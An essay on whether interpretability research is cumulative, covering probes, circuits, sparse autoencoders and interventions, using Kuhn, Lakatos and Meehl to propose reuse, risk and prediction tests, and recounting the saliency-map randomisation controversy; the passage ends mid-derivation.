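# Is interpretability research cumulative, and how could we tell?

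## What interpretability research studies and how

Interpretability researchers study what a trained neural network computes internally and why it produces its outputs. The people who build a network usually do not know this. They choose its layout, training data and training procedure, and the procedure then finds a way of doing the task that nobody wrote down. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that researchers understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Researchers have tried a series of methods to meet this high standard since about 2013, and they disagree about how much each method contributed to the next.

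### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data, after which the weights stay fixed. The calculation runs in stages called *layers*, each of which works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its *activations*. A *neuron* is a small step in the calculation that multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero.

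Most of the networks that researchers now argue about are language models. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities from raw scores called *logits*.

A language model only predicts next tokens, so to find out whether it classifies the sentence "The film was not bad" as positive or negative, a researcher can put the sentence in a prompt, "Review Text: The film was not bad. Review Sentiment:", and compare the logits for "Positive" and "Negative". If the logit for "Positive" is higher, the researcher counts the classification as positive. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses this prompt format.

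The phrase "not bad" is a useful test because both words lean negative on their own. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) describes a simple attention-based classifier that in effect added up the words' scores, so putting "not" before a negative adjective made the phrase more negative. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), Li, Chen and colleagues found that their network placed "not bad" closer to negative words than to positive ones. They did not treat this as an error, since linguists have long noted that "not bad" and "not good" are not exact opposites.

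Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. In a transformer each token starts out as a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers often study because of its size. The list passes through the layers (GPT-2 small has 12), and each layer adds something to it. This running list is the *residual stream*, a way of describing transformers that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In symbols, for layer ℓ,

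$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream halfway through, when it already includes the attention term. Since every step is an addition, researchers can split the final stream into the separate contributions of the model's parts.

The attention term comes from several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. At the token "bad", it compares a list of numbers computed from "bad" (the query) with other lists (the keys), one computed from each token up to and including "bad". It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at "bad". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that heads read only from the current position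 and earlier ones. The stream at "not" therefore can't hold any information about "bad", so the model has to combine the two words at "bad" or later. The other term comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately.

### The methods, in rough order of appearance

A *saliency map* gives each part of an input a score that is meant to show how much it mattered to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for image classifiers. They took the score $S_c$ that the network gave to a class such as "dog" and calculated how fast it would change if each pixel changed slightly:

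$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $I_0$ is the image, and each pixel's score is the absolute value of $w$ at that pixel. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Li and colleagues did the same for words. All three of their networks gave "hate" a high score in "I hate the movie". For "The film was not bad", the method would give each word a score, probably high for "not" and "bad". The result is a claim about the input, that the verdict was sensitive to these words. Because the scores drop the sign, the map does not show whether "not" pushed the verdict up or down.

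A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as part of speech, from a network's activations. The researcher runs many labelled sentences through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from them, without changing the network. Probes became popular among language researchers between 2016 and 2019, after a few earlier studies. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error in naming the pictured object fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers.

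A simple probe also defines a *direction*, a fixed way of combining a layer's activations into a single number, or reading. Tigges and colleagues fitted sentiment directions on a few dozen adjectives and followed the readings through the layers of GPT-2 small. In "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" began negative and turned positive after a few layers. Over 27 examples of negation, the reading flipped between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had fitted the direction. A probe on the film sentence might show the same switch at "bad". That would be a claim about a representation, namely that the activations at this layer contain the information in a form a simple classifier can extract.

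Other researchers studied *single neurons*. They had done so in image networks before 2013, and from about 2015 they did so in language networks too, where they found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. The usual procedure is to run a lot of text through the network, collect the passages on which one neuron is most active, and look for what they have in common. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found their example differently. They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, then fitted a sentiment classifier to all the units and noticed that one unit carried most of the signal. That unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together.

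GPT-2 small has neurons closer to the film sentence. Tigges and colleagues describe one in its seventh layer that is strongly active on "but" when the word follows "not bad", and another that is active on negative words after contractions such as "didn't". Findings of this sort are claims about a component: this neuron responds to that pattern. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. (A *feature* is a property of the input that a network is thought to represent internally.)

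Work on *circuits* began around 2020 with image networks and soon moved to language models. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular task. Tigges and colleagues traced one in GPT-2 small using very short film reviews built from a template. Each review has one adjective for the film and one verb for the writer's reaction, both positive or both negative, and ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", which the model has to continue. The circuit consists of nine attention heads. Some of them read the adjective and the verb and write a summary at the position of "movie" in the last phrase, although that word has no sentiment of its own. Later heads read both the summary and the original words and write to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

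Negation requires a more complex mechanism than this. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two models with about seven and eight billion weights. They found that the models recall animals in general while suppressing amphibians but also, more prominently, build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes the right answers directly. Attention first moves "not" onto the negated word, and attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation to the end of the prompt. If film reviews work the same way, which Zhou and colleagues did not test, a circuit for the running example would have early heads copying "not" onto "bad", middle layers forming something like "mildly good", and later heads moving it to the position where the model outputs "Positive". This is a claim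 about a mechanism because it specifies the parts, the order in which they act, and what each passes on.

*Sparse autoencoders*, or SAEs, came into wide use for language models in 2023. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i(x)\, f_i$$

The $f_i$ are the $D$ dictionary items, each a direction, and the coefficients $\alpha_i(x)$ are nearly all zero for any given input. The main difference from a probe is that researchers don't specify in advance which properties the SAE should find. According to Zhou and colleagues, an MLP in a modern language model typically has more than 10,000 neurons, and an SAE can reduce the number of active items to fewer than 100. The researcher then labels each item by looking at the text on which it is active. For the film sentence,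 the result might be a short list of items active at "bad", perhaps one for film reviews and one for criticism that the writer takes back. The list by itself is again a claim about a representation, though researchers also use SAE items as the parts of a circuit.

### Testing a causal claim

A probe's output or the passages that most activate a neuron show that an activation correlates with some property of the text. To find out whether the model's output depends on that activation, researchers change it and observe the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term *mechanistic interpretability* for work that engages with a network's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions. By that definition, an ordinary probe doesn't qualify unless someone uses the direction it found to intervene. Researchers mainly use three kinds of intervention.

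In *ablation*, the researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures the change in the output. If a certain head brings "not" to "bad", then ablating it should shift the model's output on the film sentence towards "Negative". Researchers can also ablate a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Tigges and colleagues did this with their sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model, on film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation mark that closes it.

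Removing something can also improve a network's performance. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), an early work on the technique, proposed looking for such cases to find what a network wrongly relies on. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of negated prompts on which the model preferred the right answer rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They concluded that those layers had been promoting the answer that would fit without the "not".

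*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. The researcher pairs "The film was not bad" with a sentence of the same length and opposite verdict, say "The film was so bad", and saves all the activations from the first. Then the model processes the second sentence, except that at one chosen place, such as the output of a single head at "bad", the researcher substitutes the saved activation. If the verdict moves towards "Positive", that place carries part of the difference between the two sentences. Repeating this place by place shows where the relevant information travels, and this is how researchers find most circuits. Patching too can be limited to one direction $d$ (of length one), in which case the new activation is

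$$o_{\text{orig}} - (o_{\text{orig}}\cdot d)\,d + (o_{\text{new}}\cdot d)\,d$$

Tigges and colleagues reversed a smaller Pythia model's prediction in 53.5% of 460 pairs of review phrases using their best sentiment direction, compared with 0.6% using a random direction.

In *steering*, the researcher adds a direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction as it continued the text. The continuations changed gradually from praise to condemnation and stayed fairly coherent. Radford and colleagues had done something similar in 2017 by holding their sentiment unit at a fixed value while the network generated reviews. A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but Barez and colleagues point out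 that this is much weaker than showing the mechanism by which the model normally produces it.

### Who does the work

The field grew out of separate communities. Computer vision researchers at Oxford developed saliency maps for deep image classifiers, and academics who study language processing did much of the early probing. The two groups worked on related questions and sometimes used similar techniques, but people often treated their work as separate. AI companies have taken part since at least OpenAI's work on the sentiment unit. Sharkey and colleagues' review had co-authors at companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at universities including MIT, Harvard and Tel Aviv University, and at research organisations outside industry and academia, such as EleutherAI.

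Independent researchers and newcomers also contribute a good deal. The sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues came partly out of MATS, a mentoring programme that gave the team funding, lodging and office space in Berkeley for two months. Their mentor, Neel Nanda, listed himself on the paper as independent. Some of this work appears outside journals and conferences. In their overview of the field's methods, Barez and colleagues use one colour for formally published papers and another for results released without peer review.

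## What it means for a field to be cumulative

A field is *cumulative* over a period if its researchers know more about their subject at the end than at the start, partly because of what earlier researchers found out. Researchers in a field that starts from scratch every few years may know a good deal at any given moment, but they aren't building on earlier work. Interpretability research was cumulative from 2016 to 2026 if people can explain more about trained networks in 2026 than they could in 2016, and would be able to explain less without the results from the years in between.

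Bird (2007) argues in *What is Scientific Progress?* that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. The idea is much older. The historian George Sarton wrote in 1936 that acquiring and organising knowledge was the only truly cumulative human activity, a view that many philosophers of science later challenged, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002). Knowledge is a demanding standard because it excludes whatever researchers merely believe. Some apparent failures still meet it, since people who find out that a claim is false have learned something.

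### Activity, tools, usefulness and consensus

A field can produce many papers but little knowledge. In the 1960s, social psychologists studied the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals do. *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (Meehl, 1978) describes Cartwright's review of 196 papers on the subject. Most of them tried to explain why groups are riskier, but their combined results cast doubt on whether groups are riskier at all. Cartwright considered the original problem unsolved after ten years of research. Careful work doesn't guarantee knowledge either. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that the seventeenth-century literature on witchcraft was full of careful observations, sworn evidence and even experiments.

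Better tools are easy to mistake for knowledge. If an engineer builds a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations more accurately, the tool has improved, but nobody has yet used it to learn anything about the model. A theory can also be useful without being true. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, mentions that surveyors learn an earth-centred astronomy because it works for surveying. Similarly, steering can work even when nobody understands the mechanism.

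Consensus is the most contentious of these. Lakatos rejected it outright in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), a BBC radio talk, arguing that many people have been totally committed to absurd beliefs. Kuhn gave the scientific community much more authority and doubted that any criterion was better than its decision. But he also observed that the winners of a scientific dispute will naturally describe the outcome as progress, and that they write the textbooks. Interpretability researchers agree on too little for consensus to settle much about whether their field is cumulative. Where they do converge quickly, as many did on sparse autoencoders, one still has to ask what evidence persuaded them.

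### Kuhn, Lakatos and Meehl

Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that science accumulates knowledge only some of the time. A *paradigm*, for him, is an achievement such as Newton's mechanics that gives a community its problems, methods and standards. *Normal science* extends the paradigm. This work is cumulative because scientists pick problems they can solve with concepts and instruments close to the ones they have. In a revolution, the community replaces its paradigm with an incompatible one and may lose some of the old one's explanations.

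His example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. They also thought all metals contained it, which explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Lavoisier's chemistry dropped phlogiston without offering another explanation for the resemblance. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists stopped expecting a theory to explain why substances have the qualities they do. They returned to the question only in the twentieth century, with great success.

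Kuhn still considered himself a firm believer in progress. He thought that later theories solve more puzzles, and more precisely, and that scientists rarely accept a new paradigm unless it can do much of what the old one could. But he denied that successive theories come closer to describing what really exists. He also thought that before a field has its first paradigm, progress is very hard to see except within a single school, because each school keeps questioning the foundations of the others. This seems to describe interpretability, where researchers disagree about whether to study neurons, circuits or patterns spread across many neurons.

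Lakatos wanted a standard that didn't depend on anyone's approval. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, sets three conditions for a new theory $T'$ to overturn an old one $T$. The new theory has to predict facts that were improbable or impossible according to the old one, it has to explain everything the old one got right, and experiments have to confirm some of the new predictions. If $C(T)$ stands for all that a theory predicts and $U(T)$ for the part that no experiment has contradicted, the conditions come roughly to

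$$U(T) \subseteq C(T') \quad\text{and}\quad \text{experiments confirm some } p \in C(T') \setminus C(T)$$

A series of theories that keeps meeting these conditions is *progressive*. It is *degenerating* if each new version only accommodates facts that were already known. Lakatos's favourite example of progress was Halley's prediction, based on Newton's theory, that a comet would return. It returned on schedule, years after Halley's death.

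To see the difference in interpretability, suppose a researcher claims that a certain attention head carries "not" to the adjective that follows, but the head does nothing on "The film was hardly bad". The researcher could add "except for 'hardly'", which protects the claim but adds no new knowledge. Or they could propose that another head handles adverbs of this kind, and predict that ablating that head will disrupt the model's classification of "scarcely bad" but not of "not bad". If the prediction is right, the revised claim still covers the old successes and has also led to a new fact.

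In the histories that Kuhn and Lakatos tell, one theory eventually beats another. Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, thought that this didn't happen in much of his own discipline. In its "soft" areas, such as social and personality psychology, he repeatedly saw psychologists greet a theory with enthusiasm and apply it widely, make more and more excuses as negative results came in, and finally "just sort of lose interest". When Meehl was a student around 1940, the journals were full of studies on "level of aspiration" in schizophrenics, juvenile delinquents and honours students. Decades later, textbooks gave the concept a couple of sentences or left it out of the index, though nobody had refuted it or built it into anything larger. Meehl (1990) repeated the diagnosis twelve years after first making it.

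Meehl blamed the subject matter in part, and listed twenty features that make human psychology hard to study scientifically. Some of them don't apply to neural networks. A therapist may never learn which childhood event mattered, whereas an interpretability researcher with access to the model can record every activation and rerun the same input with a single change. Other difficulties do apply. Psychologists struggle to divide behaviour into meaningful units, and interpretability researchers have the same trouble deciding what counts as a feature. On balance, interpretability researchers have less excuse than Meehl's colleagues for leaving claims unsettled.

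### Findings, methods and theory

A field can accumulate at least three kinds of thing. *Findings* are claims about particular networks or families of networks, for instance that GPT-2 small summarises the sentiment of a template review at the word "movie". *Methods* are procedures for producing findings, including the controls that catch bad ones. *Theory* is a general account of why the findings hold and what else to expect. Superposition would count as theory if it held up.

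A field can do well on one of these and badly on another. According to Kuhn, people who wrote about electricity in the early eighteenth century had far more information than their predecessors two hundred years earlier, but still no common framework. In the half-century after 1740, researchers found few new kinds of electrical phenomena but came to agree on foundations, and as a result the work of the late eighteenth century looks much more like modern science. Findings can also stay useful after a field abandons the theory behind them. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in innate attractions between substances went looking for new reactions, and Kuhn thought the later work of Lavoisier and Dalton would make no sense without the data those chemists collected.

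Kuhn used painting as an example of how methods accumulate. From antiquity to the Renaissance, people considered it *the* cumulative discipline, because painters kept inventing techniques, from foreshortening to the handling of light and shade, that made pictures more lifelike. These techniques counted as progress only while everyone agreed that a picture should look like its subject, a goal painters later gave up. Interpretability methods clearly do get passed on. Tigges and colleagues, for example, used fitted directions, single neurons, ablation and patching in one study of sentiment. But as with painting, people who disagree about what an explanation is for will also disagree about whether a new method is an improvement.

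### Three tests

Three tests follow from the definition. If later knowledge depends on earlier work, researchers should be *reusing* findings. If it is knowledge and not just belief, they should have *tested* their claims in ways that could have shown them to be false, and given some of them up. If it is knowledge about networks, it should help them *predict* what networks do.

A finding passes the reuse test if some later work would have to change if the finding were wrong. Using somebody else's sentiment direction to explain how a different model handles sarcasm counts as reuse, but mentioning it in an introduction along with fifteen other papers does not. Citation counts can mislead because most citations are of the second type. Reuse is also weak evidence that a finding is true. Psychologists applied the concept of level of aspiration to one population after another, and a field can build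 on a false finding for years before anybody checks it.

The risk test goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should say in advance which result would make them give up a theory. A claim passes if someone specified such a result, someone ran the experiment, and other researchers on the subject took notice of the outcome. Across a whole field, one would expect a fair number of claims to be refuted. If none of a hundred claims had been, that would suggest nobody had tested them seriously.

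Many tests could hardly fail. Meehl's main complaint about psychology was that researchers predicted only that two groups would differ, when nearly any two groups differ slightly in nearly any respect. He recommended predicting an approximate value, an ordering or the shape of a curve instead. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem because almost any ablation changes a model's output a little. This is why Tigges and colleagues also removed random directions. If that had done as much damage as removing the sentiment direction, it would have cast doubt on their claim.

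A field can also produce refutations that everyone ignores. Lakatos thought this was normal. He said scientists have "thick skins", call the awkward result an anomaly, and turn to other problems. So besides finding a paper that refutes a method, we have to check whether people who used the method afterwards ran the control that exposed its flaw, or at least made smaller claims.

For the prediction test, a researcher uses an explanation to forecast held-out behaviour, meaning what the model does on inputs, interventions or tasks that played no part in building the explanation. This is stricter than Lakatos's version, since he counted a theory as predicting a fact even if people already knew it. The forecast also has to beat a *baseline*, a simpler method of making the same forecast. Imagine an explanation that correctly predicts a model's verdict on 90% of new film reviews. If the model labels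 88% of all reviews positive, then someone who knows nothing about its internals can guess "positive" every time and be right 88% of the time. With $a$ for the accuracy of the explanation and $b$ for that of the baseline, the share of the baseline's errors that the explanation removes is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.90-0.88}{1-0.88} \approx 0.17$$

or about a sixth. Without the baseline, 90% would look like near-complete understanding.

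Researchers can predict a network's output perfectly on any input they have by running it. But running it on ten thousand prompts doesn't show which other prompts would make it misbehave, or what will happen after someone removes a component. An explanation would be worth having for these predictions. Even accurate predictions may not single out one explanation, since rival explanations of the same network can lead to the same predictions.

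### Five outcomes for a claim

The risk test requires recording which of five outcomes each claim had. A claim is *confirmed* if it held when others tested it, *narrowed* if it held only in a smaller scope, *refuted* if it failed, *replaced* if a better account absorbed it, and *dropped* if people stopped working on it without settling it.

Here are ten invented claims about an imaginary model that classifies film reviews, with an equally invented history for each.

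| Invented claim | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One head copies "not" onto the next adjective | Two teams tried new reviews and prompt formats, and it held | Confirmed |
| Ablating one late layer makes "not bad" negative | Another team retrained the model from scratch and found the same | Confirmed |
| A sentiment direction works on all English text | It worked on book and restaurant reviews, which were new, but not on news | Narrowed |
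| Commas and full stops both store sentiment | In new texts, only commas did | Narrowed |
| Steering can reverse any verdict | It could in French as well as English, but not for star ratings | Narrowed |
| One neuron responds only to sarcasm | On a new set of texts it responded to dates too | Refuted |
| The model ignores film titles | Swapping titles changed a fifth of its verdicts | Refuted |
| Two heads handle "not" and "never" | A broader account explained this and correctly predicted a third head for "hardly" | Replaced |
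| One SAE item stands for irony | Two papers disagreed, and nobody returned to it | Dropped |
| The model fixes its verdict halfway through a review | Nobody tested it | Dropped |

Researchers answered eight of the ten claims: they confirmed two, narrowed three, replaced one, and rejected the two about sarcasm and film titles. Six of those answers left a claim that still stands. If the researchers had quietly abandoned the sarcasm and film title claims instead of testing them, the same six claims would stand, but two fewer would have an answer. A newcomer would have no way of knowing that the "sarcasm neuron" also responds to dates, and might spend a year studying it.

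This is why refuting a claim counts as progress and silently dropping it does not. People learn from a refutation that the claim is false, and usually which control exposed it, so they can run that control on similar claims. When a claim is silently dropped, they can't tell whether it was false, true but boring, or abandoned because the only person working on it changed jobs. Dropping a question may still be sensible, and chemists did eventually return to the qualities of metals, but the field makes no progress on a dropped question until someone returns to it.

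Scoring real claims involves judgement, especially about narrowing. Kuhn noticed that any theory can be rescued by restricting it to the cases where it has already worked. Even phlogiston theory would be safe if its supporters had applied it only to the phenomena it explained well. But a theory restricted in this way can't predict new cases. A claim should therefore count as narrowed only if the smaller version still covers cases that nobody had tried, and has held in a few of them. The three narrowed claims in the table all meet this condition. It also helps to write down a claim's original wording before looking at what happened later, because people tend to remember a failed claim as more modest than it was.

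Lakatos held that there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory, so he would have accepted the category "replaced" but not "refuted". That makes sense for a theory as large as Newtonian mechanics, where scientists can adjust many auxiliary assumptions before they have to change the core. A claim about what one neuron responds to depends on far fewer such assumptions, so a single good experiment can often refute it.

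### The sceptical argument

Critics of interpretability research use its history to argue that its current results deserve little trust. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Each earlier method won wide belief.
2. Controls later undid much of what the method had seemed to show.
3. Researchers believe today's methods on similar grounds.
4. So they should expect controls to undo much of today's work as well.

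Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that new findings in the field have routinely caused excitement but none have held up over time. They discuss five cases: pictures that show what activates a neuron in an image classifier, saliency maps, a neuron in the language model BERT, a circuit in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and sparse autoencoders. They recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and assuming, when planning strategy, that it will not work out. The same history could support the milder conclusion that researchers should carry on but try much harder to catch their own mistakes, because no outside benchmark will catch them.

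The first premise needs evidence of what people believed at the time. Heavy use of a method is weak evidence of belief, because many researchers use a tool while doubting the larger claims that others make for it. How the methods are chosen also matters, because a critic who starts from known disappointments will find that every method on the list disappointed.

Supporting the second premise requires knowing how common failures are among all the claims that interpretability researchers have made, and five cases show only that failures happen. The five also failed in different ways, even as Hendrycks and Hiscott describe them. The pattern in the BERT neuron vanished when researchers switched to another dataset, which looks like a refutation. The Chinchilla components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, which is closer to narrowing the original claim. Sparse autoencoders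 lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, which counts against their usefulness for that job more directly than against any particular finding about a model.

Psychologists have measured how often a sample of published results replicates, and interpretability lacks a comparable figure. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect. Only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large on average. A repeat can fail by chance or because the circumstances differed, so this doesn't show that 64% of the original claims were false. But because nobody had picked the sample for its failures, the rate gives a sceptic about psychology better evidence than a list of famous failures would.

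The third premise requires comparing the evidence behind older claims with the evidence behind current ones. If researchers in 2015 relied on striking pictures and researchers in 2026 rely on interventions, random controls and baselines, then the grounds are no longer similar, and the earlier failures are weaker evidence about current work. The controls would themselves be a form of accumulation. If most current papers still rest on a handful of persuasive examples, the premise holds. The premise also applies to *representation engineering*, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has helped to develop it, and its supporters would have to show that it rests on better evidence than the methods they want to scale down.

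Hendrycks and Hiscott have another argument that would support the conclusion without relying on history. The weights of a modern AI model take up terabytes, but people can only work with a short explanation. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. This is a serious problem for explaining an entire model. It is a weaker objection to a claim about one behaviour, such as how a model handles "not", though even there users may most need to know about the exceptions.

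Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion concerns how confident people should be in today's explanations, not whether the field has made progress. Dellsén makes a related point against Bird in *Scientific Progress Without Justification*. If accepting a new theory is progress only when scientists have the justification that knowledge requires, then progress becomes implausibly rare in any domain where they know that most earlier theories failed. They may have finally found the right theory and still have good reason to doubt it. Dellsén would count this as progress anyway, whereas under the definition used here they would have to wait for the tests, which seems the safer rule for anyone who wants to rely on the result.

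### Does a young field need benchmarks?

Some interpretability researchers think it's too early for tests of this kind. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note that Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argue that a field without a paradigm should be suspicious of summary numbers. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, so no experiment to choose between the listed explanations could have given the right answer. Interpretability may be at a similar stage, as even the idea that models have "features" is open to debate. Olah and Jermyn criticise papers that measure a metric with great rigour but merely assert that it tracks the property of interest. When their own team tested a change to the way it trained learned dictionaries, the summary statistics looked promising, and the team realised they were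 misleading only after inspecting the features.

Instead of metrics, they propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so complex that it can't be noise or an artifact of the measuring instrument. Robert Hooke, for example, needed no error bars when he saw cells through a microscope. They give the weights between curve detectors in an image network as another example. They also describe a case where the signal fails. Some saliency maps look highly structured, but most of that structure comes from the input image, so the maps may reveal little about the network. They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

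There are two good replies to this objection. First, without shared comparisons, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, and an outsider with an odd idea can't show that it works better than theirs, so the lack of comparisons doesn't make a field open to new ideas. Second, a benchmark can be temporary. A team can build one with little effort to compare methods on a single question and discard it when the question changes, while researchers continue exploring.

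The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears. Olah and Jermyn object to trusting a single number before anyone knows what it measures, but neither the reuse test nor the risk test needs one. In their own story about the dictionaries, researchers put a claim at risk by looking closely at the features, and then gave it up. The signal of structure can show that there is something to explain. But Olah and Jermyn concede that people could still argue over how to interpret the curve detectors, and later researchers would need to test and build on that interpretation.

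It is harder to say how long to wait before judging a research programme, and Lakatos set no deadline. He thought critics should treat young programmes leniently, because some take decades to produce their first successful predictions. He also didn't think it dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme in the hope of turning it around. But he did insist that its supporters keep a public record of its successes and failures, which interpretability researchers can do at any stage, even without a benchmark.

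## Refuted claims: saliency maps and the randomisation test

Research on saliency maps shows how a claim can be refuted in interpretability. People made a fairly definite claim about the maps, other researchers specified a result that would count against it and ran the experiment, and critics then disputed the experiment.

### What people thought the maps showed

The simplest saliency map scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score, $\partial S_c/\partial I$. Simonyan and colleagues justified it by starting from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, so pixels with large weights matter most. A deep network isn't linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with the derivatives at $I_0$ as its weights. In a colour image, each pixel gets the largest absolute derivative among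 its colour channels.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-scoring pixels to coincide with the object, and they used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was impressive because they had trained their network only on image labels, not boxes. This is evidence that the maps find objects, but not that they show what the network used. If a network recognised a certain fish by the hands of the angler holding it, an accurate map of what the network used would do badly in this competition.

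Raw derivative maps are noisy. *Guided backpropagation*, from 2014, produces much cleaner pictures. It computes the derivative in the usual way, working backwards from the output, but sets negative values to zero at every unit that itself turns negative totals into zero. *Integrated gradients*, from 2017, deals with another problem, which is that a network already certain of its answer may hardly react to a small change in any pixel. The method averages the derivatives along a straight path from an uninformative baseline $b$, often a black image, to the actual image $x$. Pixel $i$ then gets the score

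$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i}\right|_{z\,=\,(1-t)\,b\,+\,t\,x} dt$$

The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline.

People used all these methods to show which parts of an image a network had relied on. One group built guided backpropagation into a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound scans. But according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), nobody had correct maps to compare the results with, and visual appeal often guided the design of new methods.

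### The randomised-network control

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that outlines sharp changes in brightness. It doesn't involve a neural network at all, but Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network looked at the bird, when the method would have outlined the bird regardless of the network. Their test separates these possibilities:

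1. Compute the saliency map of an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map of the same image again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with several measures of similarity.

A saliency map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal when the network's weights are randomised. If it barely changes, it can't help anyone find out what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, randomising its weights in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and items of clothing.

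Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which computes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but positive and negative scores swapped almost immediately, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. The outline remains because the method multiplies the derivatives by the image (minus the baseline). In a picture of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero, and the digit stands out even if the derivatives are random.

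In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. Because the labels were random, these networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but their results came close to a verdict against guided backpropagation.

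### Why guided backpropagation copies the image

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had worked out why this happens. They started with a small convolutional network, which slides many little filters over the image, and gave it random weights. A filter $w$ is active on an image patch $y$ if $w^\top y > 0$. The active filters differ from one another, but on average they point in the direction of the patch:

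$$\mathbb{E}\left[w \mid w^\top y > 0\right] \propto \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

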